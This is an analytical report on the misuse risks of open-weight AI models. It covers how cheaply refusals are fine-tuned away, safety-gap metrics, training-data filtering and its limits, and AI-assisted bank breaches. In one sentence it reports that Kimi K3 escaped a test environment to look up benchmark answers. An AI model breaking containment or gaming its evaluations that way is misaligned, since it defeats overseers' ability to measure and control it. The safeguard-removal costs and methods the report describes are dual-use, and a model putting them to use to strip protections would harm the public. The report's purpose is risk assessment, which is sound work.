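In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party said in a joint report that anyone could strip the safeguards from the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai), presumably GLM-5.3, "for a few thousand dollars in compute". In the same passage, the committees cite a September finding by an American AI developer that closely matches Anthropic's report, so their figure probably comes from Anthropic's $4,400 and should not count as a second estimate.

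### Whether larger models cost more

Larger models cost more to alter when the method stays the same. The computing bill is the number of accelerators times the hours used times the hourly price of each. A model with more weights needs more memory and usually more calculation for each training example. In the Llama 3 tests, the larger model had almost nine times as many weights as the smaller one and took nine times as long.

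If that pattern continued up to a trillion weights, K2.5 would have cost about $36, fourteen times the $2.50 for the larger Llama. The testers' limit of $500 is much higher. Part of the difference may come from spreading a very large model over several accelerators, which is harder to set up and wastes some computing time. Failed attempts also cost money. For GLM-5.3, Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would spend little more than a quarter of what its own test cost on the same model.

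Better methods can make refusals cheaper to remove even as models get larger. The cost for a model with 70 billion weights fell from under $200 to under $2.50 in about nine months, although part of that drop reflects differences in what each team counted. *Badllama 3* also found that newer methods were another three to five times faster. But the newest large models can still take far longer than Llama 3, which took minutes, while GLM-5.3 took 2,200 hours.

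If the cost of removing refusals rises in proportion to the number of weights, the $500 limit for K2.5 becomes about $1,400 for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. This is a rough guess, since K3 has a different design. Renting the 32 accelerators in Hyperstack's guide to running K3 would cost that much in about 22 hours, so anyone who can afford to run K3 privately for a week can probably afford to remove its refusals.

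None of these figures includes wages. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the ten hours of work on K2.5 would cost $1,000, at least twice as much as the computing. A criminal group may find it harder to recruit someone who can do the work than to pay for it.

But one such person is enough, because altered models are easy to share. *Badllama 3* describes an add-on of under 100 megabytes that removes the refusals from any copy of Llama 3. Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

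### Measuring the safety gap

The cost of removing refusals says nothing about how dangerous the result is. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed a way to measure that. They define the safety gap as the difference in a model's effective dangerous capability before and after someone removes its safeguards. Effective dangerous capability means how well the model can give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, so it depends on both what the model knows and whether it complies:

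effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = capability after removal − capability before removal

The Far.ai researchers measured accuracy with multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless but test knowledge related to weapons. Their software recorded which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, so a model that would have refused in writing still got a score for its knowledge. To measure compliance, they asked the model 283 openly harmful questions about biological weapons and had another AI model judge whether it had complied.

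They tested five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy rose with size, from around 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

Suppose that the smallest and the largest model both went from 5% to 95%. Their scores would be:

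- 1 billion weights: 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03 before, and 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 after
- 405 billion weights: 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.04 before, and 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 after

The safety gap is about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. With their refusals intact, the two models look almost equally harmless, although the large one is much more capable. A safety test of an unaltered open-weight model can therefore mislead, because the refusals hide this difference in ability and an operator can remove them.

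Multiplying by raw accuracy understates the effect of model size, because a model with no knowledge of biology would still get about 25% of the four-choice questions right by guessing. Corrected for guessing, the small model scores 40% and the large one 80%, so the large model has about twice as much biology knowledge.

The measure has other weaknesses. A multiple-choice quiz is a poor substitute for a long practical task, and the formula overstates the danger if a model does worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same growth with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but they tested only these two families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist retraining. They could not find a public benchmark of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one would be risky.

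A small safety gap can mean that the safeguards held, that the model knows little, or that its refusals were weak to begin with. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model complied with many more harmful questions than the others before anyone altered it, which narrowed its gap without making it safer. The same would apply to K2.5 on weapons-related questions that it already answered as released. For a private operator, what the model can do after its safeguards are removed matters more than the gap.

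Developers could measure that capability before they publish the weights. In July 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss the following month. The K2.5 evaluation also includes one, which CAISI, a government testing body, left out of its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2.

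### Whether retraining damages the model

Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could also make it less capable, though the results depend on how testers measure ability. Lermen and colleagues tested their altered Llama 2 on two standard multiple-choice benchmarks. It scored 63% on one that covers many school and university subjects and 83% on one that tests common sense, compared with 62% and 82% for the original.

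Dombrowski and colleagues also had the models write answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, which an Anthropic model rated. After fine-tuning, the ratings were typically 10 to 30 percentage points lower, a drop that the multiple-choice tests had not shown. Larger models had smaller drops. When the researchers changed the weights directly, without training on examples, the answers stayed about as good as before.

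These results suggest that damage is a bigger problem for someone altering a small model on a laptop than for someone altering K2.5 or GLM-5.3. They also suggest caution about any report that an altered model kept its abilities. A short quiz can miss damage to long answers, and neither a quiz nor a trivia test shows whether the model can still carry out a task of several hundred steps, which is the ability that matters for hacking.

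Fine-tuning can also damage the safeguards by accident. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless examples weakened a model's refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model to write medical notes might therefore make it less safe, and if the hospital shared that model, others could misuse it.

### Misuse of closed models

Closed models are also vulnerable to these attacks, including retraining, because some providers let customers fine-tune them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that removed a closed model's protections through such a service. But the provider can detect this kind of attack and withdraw access.

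Retraining is also more reliable than a simple jailbreak. When Lermen and colleagues tried a well-known jailbreak on the original Llama 2 models, the models still refused 35–55% of harmful requests. The same jailbreak reduced refusals to zero on two of the retrained models. An operator with a retrained model also does not need to find a new jailbreak each time the provider blocks an old one.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own models. Fasano and colleagues used three techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, but according to Vonk, they could try only one of them on Claude, and it failed. The other two require more control than Anthropic's service gives its customers. The result is evidence that keeping the weights private prevents some attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether Claude's refusal training is stronger than GLM-5.3's, and it doesn't show how well that training would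 survive if someone stole the weights.

### What a willing model can do

Removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge. The Llama 3 tests support this, since accuracy scores barely changed. A model that cannot do something before the change still cannot do it afterwards, and much of what it can explain may already be in textbooks or on the internet. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues themselves saw limited scope for misusing the models of the time.

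That made the loss of Llama 2's refusals mostly a warning about later models. Removing refusals matters more in GLM-5.3 because it is more capable. In Anthropic's tests, cited by Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known Chrome flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a second set of 100 tasks that involved taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, succeeded in none. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals therefore gives attackers an ability they could not have got from GLM-5.2.

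Test results do not show whether anyone has used a model in a serious attack. According to Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, whose argument is reported in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. It does count against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but a month is a short time to investigate a break-in, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on a private machine.

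## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material before release

In October 2026, Moonshot cut material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Removing a model's refusals lets it help with an attack but teaches it nothing new, so an operator who removes them should gain little if the model was not trained on hacking material. Moonshot reported that the cut lowered the model's score on a hacking test by about a tenth. In December, AISI found that K3.1 Pro could attack simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which had been at the frontier in June.

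### What Moonshot removed

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes data filtering as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because an operator cannot reactivate a skill that the model never learned.

While training K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the company's announcement, reports that Moonshot identified two causes. One was security material scattered through the general data used in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final training. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards it for success. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

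These cuts came late, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with extra training, and the company did not report cutting anything from pre-training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research showing that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training. Whatever K3 learned about hacking then was presumably still in the weights when the extra training began.

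AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, an open-weight model can be very good at hacking as long as some closed models are better. Moonshot also argued that open weights help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually.

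### The scores with and without the cut

Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task to achieve arbitrary code execution with the program's usual protections on. Maier gives the two scores for K3.1 Pro, and Constantin adds Moonshot's figures for K3 and for a newer DeepSeek model.

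| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cut | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Removing the hacking material lowered the score by about a tenth, from 90.5% to 81.0%, and doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%. The higher failure rate matters to someone defending a single program, but an attacker with a list of known flaws would still get a working exploit for about four out of five.

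More attempts would help the attacker further. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would succeed in about 42% of single attempts and the unfiltered build in about 54%. A fourth attempt would then raise the released model's success rate to 89%, almost cancelling the reduction from filtering. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them, so extra attempts would help less than this estimate suggests.

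The test may also be very small. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. Moonshot may have used 42 or 63 tasks instead, but if there were 21, the unfiltered build failed two and the released build failed four. If those six failures had fallen at random between the two builds, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about two times in three. Filtering would be expected to lower the score, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

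Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Maier, AsiaOne and Constantin do not mention anyone checking whether retraining restores the lost skill, which is the main question about a filtered open-weight model. Moonshot could answer it more easily than anyone else, because it has the removed material and an unfiltered build for comparison.

Even so, Moonshot disclosed more than most developers. Maier calls the comparison rare, and it shows that the filtered model is still far better at writing exploits than K3. An attacker who wanted the performance lost to filtering could also have used V4.1-Flash, which did better on the same test.

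### AISI's December tests

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) came out on 8 December, about a month after Moonshot published the weights. AISI tested both models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones, and gave them the same agent software and standard security tools. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran K3.1 Pro through an API as Moonshot had released it.

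The first range, "Doing Life", imitates a small company that follows basic security advice. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and the network signs its traffic so an intruder cannot easily forge it. The model starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step attack. In "Doing Life Advanced", it starts outside with no passwords, and the only way in is through a vulnerable website. The machines behind the website have up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer rights. The third range, "Zero Energy", has no planted attack route, and a security review found no known way to break in.

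The results come from Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10 runs; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10 runs; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Completed none; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Completed none of 12 runs | Completed none of 12 runs |

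K3.1 Pro did slightly better on the first two ranges, but ten runs are too few to show that it is the better attacker. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is stronger evidence that the two models are close, because it uses every run. Both models failed on Zero Energy, which OpenAI's newer, closed GPT-6 Astra models solved in every run they completed.

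The ranges had no internet connection, which rules out cheating by looking up answers online. Constantin reported that K3 had done this in August, when it escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers.

Each successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 at API prices. An attacker also pays for failed runs. If those cost the same, one success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failed runs could cost more, since AISI allowed up to 200 million tokens per run and a stuck model may use them all. Either way, the total is far less than criminals earn from a successful ransomware attack.

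K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, although AISI used no jailbreak and did not alter the weights. An attacker would therefore not have to spend the few hundred dollars that testers spent removing K2.5's refusals. K3.1 Pro might still refuse a request that openly states a criminal purpose, as GLM-5.2 often did.

Like AISI's earlier ranges, these had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The first two had planted weaknesses, and none included the cloud services that most companies now use. AISI also did not test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot had measured.

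AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models "has broadly held" since July, when it estimated the gap at four to seven months. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published the weights about two weeks later. The later date is better for judging how long defenders had to prepare, because Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model until then. Risk can still rise while the gap holds steady, and the large advances that closed models made in the spring of 2026 have now reached open weights. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

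### How both findings can be true

Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered build of the same model, while AISI compared it with another company's model. A filtered model can be weaker than its unfiltered build and still match the frontier of a few months earlier. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered build scored 57 points higher than K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, a sixth of the gain. Nobody has published results for the unfiltered build on AISI's ranges, so it is unclear whether filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's scores there.

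The two tests also require different skills. Moonshot's test requires an exploit for one flaw in one program, while AISI's ranges require a model to find its way through a network, collect passwords and keep track of a long plan. Much of this resembles a system administrator's work, so a filter that looks for hacking material would miss much of the material that teaches it.

General coding ability probably accounts for much of the rest. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with its memory, write a small program and fix it when it fails. Training on ordinary software tasks teaches nearly all of these skills, and K3.1 Pro is strong at such tasks. According to Moonshot's post on the Kimi website, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

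Small improvements in general skill can also produce large jumps in hacking, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. The chance of completing the exploit in one attempt is p¹⁰:

- p = 0.90 gives 35%
- p = 0.98 gives 82%
- p = 0.99 gives 90%

These figures are illustrative, but they come close to Moonshot's scores for K3, the released K3.1 Pro and the unfiltered build. By this simple calculation, more practice at ordinary coding could account for the big rise from K3, while including the removed material would make each step only one percentage point more reliable. To bring the score back down to K3's level, a developer would have to make the model noticeably worse at programming, which is what most customers pay for.

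Deciding what to remove is also hard. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that deletes whole documents can lose a lot of good data. A discussion of how to fix a memory error, for example, can teach a model how to exploit one. Researchers have not yet established which training material produces which abilities, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

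### Filtering biology out of small models

The best results for filtering training data come from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

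The researchers' filter first searched for keywords, and more than 90% of documents passed without being flagged. The strict version removed all flagged documents. A milder version, used in the last part of training, sent flagged documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

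O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions, much like those in the safety-gap tests. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the existing question set right, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best of those safeguards. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also undid the added safeguards quickly, but it taught the filtered models nothing about weapons.

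Retraining for 10,000 steps took little computing in absolute terms. It ran for 17 hours on two accelerators, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour each. The researchers think that getting good training material would be a bigger obstacle than computing. The papers and questions they used came from a project that had cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

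Filtering also did not stop the models from answering well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this. But no defence or combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

The models were small, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. The test covered facts, not long tasks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Models that another project trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain.

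Hacking fits this pattern less well than biology. Some of it requires precise knowledge, such as the details of a particular flaw, but much of it is a skill that overlaps with programming. An attacker can supply the missing facts by giving the model the source code and a description of the flaw, as Moonshot's test did. Replacement training material is also easier to obtain, because security researchers publish their methods and software can check automatically whether an exploit works. Retraining would therefore probably restore hacking skill more easily than it restored biology knowledge in these experiments, though nobody has published such a test on K3.1 Pro.

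### Later tests of lasting safeguards

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the biology result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retesting two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. They started from the fact that two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers but learn at different speeds. A model may therefore be slow to learn a subject because of how its weights are arranged, rather than because it lacks the knowledge.

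Rosati and colleagues made a change to the filtered model that took little compute and did not alter its answers. After a few hundred steps of retraining, the changed model got 69.3% of the practice questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the change. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

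The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. They ran each test only three times, and for far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues. On questions the models had not been trained on, the altered filtered model still scored 54.0%, against 60.0% for the unfiltered one, although the margins of error overlap slightly. But the result does show that the number of retraining steps a model withstands is a poor measure of its safety, because a developer who reports that a model withstood 10,000 steps has tested one way of retraining it, and an attacker can use another.

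To strengthen filtering, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical text from the training data and also trained the model, at intervals during pre-training, to get worse at predicting such text. A model with a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved with size. K3.1 Pro has more than 2,000 times as many weights, so the method is a long way from practical use at that scale.

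Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. This finding concerns how much a model initially fails to learn, and does not settle how quickly someone can teach it the subject afterwards.

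In tamper-resistant training, the developer lets the model learn everything, then repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. The best-known version, TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, looked like a way to protect a finished model without filtering trillions of tokens. Qi and colleagues and Che and colleagues later found that TAR resisted retraining poorly. It also made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for these reasons and because it takes a lot of computing and is hard to get working.

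One likely reason for the failure is that the developer has to guess what attackers will do. A model trained to resist one kind of retraining may not resist another, and once the weights are public, attackers can try as many kinds as they like.

### Testing a harmful version before release

A developer can also find out what an attacker would gain from modifying a model by making the modifications first. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how. As well as removing refusals, OpenAI trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

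For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and had the model practise them with access to a web browser. The browser lets a model look up facts missing from its weights, a weakness of filtering that *Deep Ignorance* had also shown. For hacking, the model practised "capture the flag" challenges.

The harmful version stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields and did worse than the closed model o3, which was also below that level. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with other open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and found that gpt-oss might add slightly to what those models could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to the decision to publish the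 weights.

OpenAI had better training software and more experience than most attackers, so its experiments were a more demanding test than an outsider's would be. Attackers could still eventually do better, because methods improve and the weights stay available. The experiments covered two of the three categories of risk that OpenAI tracks. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method for OpenAI but did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

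Moonshot would have learned more from a test like this than from comparing two builds. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro became good at hacking as a side effect of general training, whereas an attacker would train for hacking on purpose and might get past 90.5%. The test would also have shown how much retraining it takes to undo the filtering. If a few hundred dollars' worth is enough, the filtering protects only against people who would not bother to retrain the model.

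Both companies partly justified their releases by pointing to other models. OpenAI noted that existing open-weight models were nearly as good at biology, and Moonshot noted that closed models were better at hacking. Such comparisons are reasonable for a single release, since an attacker gains little from a model no better than one already available. But each new model becomes part of the comparison for the next, so the capabilities of released models can keep rising. OpenAI also used a limit, its "High" level, that does not move when competitors release stronger models. Moonshot's stated aim contains no such limit, so a future Kimi model could be much better at hacking than K3.1 Pro and still meet that aim.

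## What the South Korean bank breaches show about misuse

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial firms and copied customers' personal data. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that the attacker used ARTEX, an AI hacking tool developed in China, with a DeepSeek model. The breaches are evidence that criminals already use cheap Chinese models in successful attacks. They are much weaker evidence that criminals remove the models' safeguards first, because this attacker probably accessed the DeepSeek model through a reseller instead of running a private copy.

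### What the attacker took

The breaches came to light on 30 September. By 6 October, they had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions (Smalley, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, 2026). Three days later, Reuters reported that at least nine banks had been targeted, though that count may include failed attempts (*Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, The Straits Times, 2026).

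Most of the figures below come from *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The Yegaram figure comes from *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026).

| Institution | People affected | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Yegaram Savings Bank | 40,000 | – |
| Shinhan Bank | About 25,000 | Names, phone numbers, annual income, loan limits |
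| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 | Credit card information |
| Hana Bank | 89 | Personal information |

Yegaram and Shinhan account for about 96% of the 68,000 people affected. Scammers could use customer details like those exposed at Shinhan to pose as lenders. The Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, warned customers to watch for phishing and loan scams.

The attacker got into one bank through a service that loan brokers use to check on applications, and into another through a system that supports employees' mobile work. The authorities told financial firms to check everything reachable from the internet for missing or weak login and access controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer. The regulator's chairman told parliament that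 the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". Both statements suggest ordinary weaknesses, but neither identifies the flaws the attacker used.

As of 8 October, the police did not know whether they were looking for one person or a group. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Personal details in the attacker's files point to a 26-year-old in southern China, but they are inconsistent and may be false.

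### How firmly investigators have identified the model

ARTEX is agent software that automates penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It has no model of its own and can connect to ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, so traces of ARTEX on a bank's network do not reveal which model it was using.

Korean officials believed that the attacker had used a tool called ARTEX, partly because a server involved in the attacks displayed Chinese text associated with it. The evidence about which AI models the attacker used comes from CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server running ARTEX and from there to another in Hong Kong, where the attacker had left ARTEX's configuration files and records of AI sessions in folders open to anyone. CrowdStrike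 concluded that ARTEX had mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and that the attacker had also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6.

This is good evidence because it comes from the attacker's own machines, but CrowdStrike is the only source. The news reports that name the model cite CrowdStrike, and the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party credit their similar statement to "public reports", so none of them independently confirms it. Configuration files also show only how someone set up the tool, not which model carried out each step at each bank.

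Despite the headlines, it is unclear whether Anthropic's Claude model took part in the case. The attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can work with other companies' models. News reports say the attacker asked "Claude" where to sell stolen Korean data, but another model may have answered.

### Whether anyone removed the safeguards

It is unknown whether anyone had altered the DeepSeek model or whether it ever refused a request. According to Bot Mutiny, CrowdStrike thinks the attacker "likely" reached the model through an intermediary that was itself "likely" a reseller, a business that sells access to AI models. A reseller can pass requests on to the developer's service or run the downloaded weights itself, and it is unknown which this one did.

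| Possible route to the model | Who could have monitored the requests | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller passing requests to DeepSeek's service | The reseller and DeepSeek | Fits CrowdStrike's finding |
| Reseller or other host running downloaded weights | That company only | Fits CrowdStrike's finding |
| Private copy run by the attacker | Nobody else | None reported |

If the attacker took the first route, they used DeepSeek's own hosted copy, with whatever filters DeepSeek had in place, and could not have retrained it, so the publication of the weights played no part in the attack. If they took the second, publication mattered because it allowed a reseller to offer the model without DeepSeek's filters. The reseller could also have offered an altered version, but there is no evidence that it did.

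The attacker may not have needed an altered version of the model. CrowdStrike found a Chinese-language prompt that told the model how to carry out penetration testing. A request for penetration testing looks legitimate, and in laboratory tests DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 rarely refused hacking tasks with no stated criminal purpose. V4.1-Flash most likely complied without being altered, but only the full session records could confirm that.

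The House committees call the Korean breaches "an early warning", soon after noting that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars. The evidence CrowdStrike described does not connect the breaches to stripped safeguards. The case weakens Lambert's argument that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, since CrowdStrike named that model the next day. But GLM-5.3 was a supplementary model, and the reports do not establish that it was used to break into anything.

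### The British report on AI-assisted attacks

Other attackers have used this combination too. On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described spies who used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a broader warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November.

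Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attacks cost less largely because attackers can combine widely available hacking agents with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers can therefore get cheap AI without downloading weights, and the Korean attacker probably did so.

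ARTEX's developer took down the code on 8 October, citing misuse, but more than six weeks later the NCSC named ARTEX as the tool getting the most attention. English and Korean versions based on the code remained available, and published model weights are just as hard to recall.

According to the NCSC, the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools added speed, thoroughness and low cost, which alone can still lead to many more attacks. Suppose one firm in 20 has left open a weakness that ordinary tools can find. Someone who checks 20 firms a month by hand will find about one victim. An agent that checks 400 firms a month will find about 20, even if it is no better than the person at examining each one.

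The NCSC also says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but many organisations do not follow it. The tools are also noisy and easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier. Large banks have more money for security than most organisations, and the attacker still breached them. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, as saying that the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". AI gives organisations less time to fix those weaknesses.

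### What monitoring a closed model can do

People misuse closed models too. In September 2026 it emerged that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support" biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A provider that notices such requests can close the account and alert the authorities, but Moonshot would not see the requests if the same person ran a private copy of Kimi K3.

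Monitoring has limits, however. A provider may recognise a dangerous project only after its model has answered many of the user's questions, and the user keeps those answers after the account is closed. The user can also return under another name or switch to an open-weight model. Monitoring can also catch the wrong person, as when OpenAI cut off Agarwal during his safety audit.

Resellers make monitoring harder. The provider sees the reseller's account, in which one attacker's requests may be mixed with those of many other customers. Blocking that account affects all of them, and the reseller can open another. If the Korean attacker's requests reached DeepSeek's own servers, DeepSeek had a chance to notice them, much as Anthropic can notice misuse of Claude. It is unknown whether DeepSeek tried.

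The evidence also differed between the two cases. A provider can find misuse in its records even when the user is careful. CrowdStrike learned which models the Korean attacker used because the attacker left folders open on a server. A more careful attacker with a private copy might have left no sign of the model. The number of known cases therefore probably understates the misuse of open-weight models.

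### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open-weight models often argue that the harm someone does with a model is the wrong measure of its risk. Some of that harm would have happened anyway, because the person could have used a search engine, an existing hacking tool or a closed model. The right measure, on this view, is marginal risk, the harm that the open model adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm without it

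A model that explains a well-known hacking technique adds little if anyone can find the same explanation online. Banning a model prevents only the harm that its users could not or would not do by other means. That harm is hard to estimate because it depends on what the attacker would have done without the model.

If the banks' weaknesses were as basic as the regulator's remarks suggest, a skilled person could probably have exploited them with ordinary hacking tools and no AI. But the attacker hit several institutions within days, and CrowdStrike thinks AI can help one person carry out many intrusions in a short time. South Korea's president said that AI now makes hacking easy for people without specialist skills. That may be true in general, but this attacker's skill is unknown. The attacker asked an AI model to write a security researcher's résumé, which could reflect real experience or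 a false identity.

The attacker could also have substituted a closed model, since ARTEX can connect to ChatGPT or Claude. Safeguards might have interfered, as they did for most of the closed models in *CyberDualEval*. But they would not necessarily have stopped this attacker, who also used Grok 4.6. Far.ai had already found universal jailbreaks for its predecessor, the closed model Grok 4.5.

Price may matter more than refusals. At the prices in AISI's July tests, $100 pays for about 357 narrow hacking tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro and eight with Claude Opus 4.5. That difference could determine how many firms an attacker reaches when looking for easy victims among hundreds. But DeepSeek could have charged the same low price for access to a closed model. Publishing the weights adds competition between hosts and prevents DeepSeek from raising the price at every host or withdrawing the model from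 all of them.

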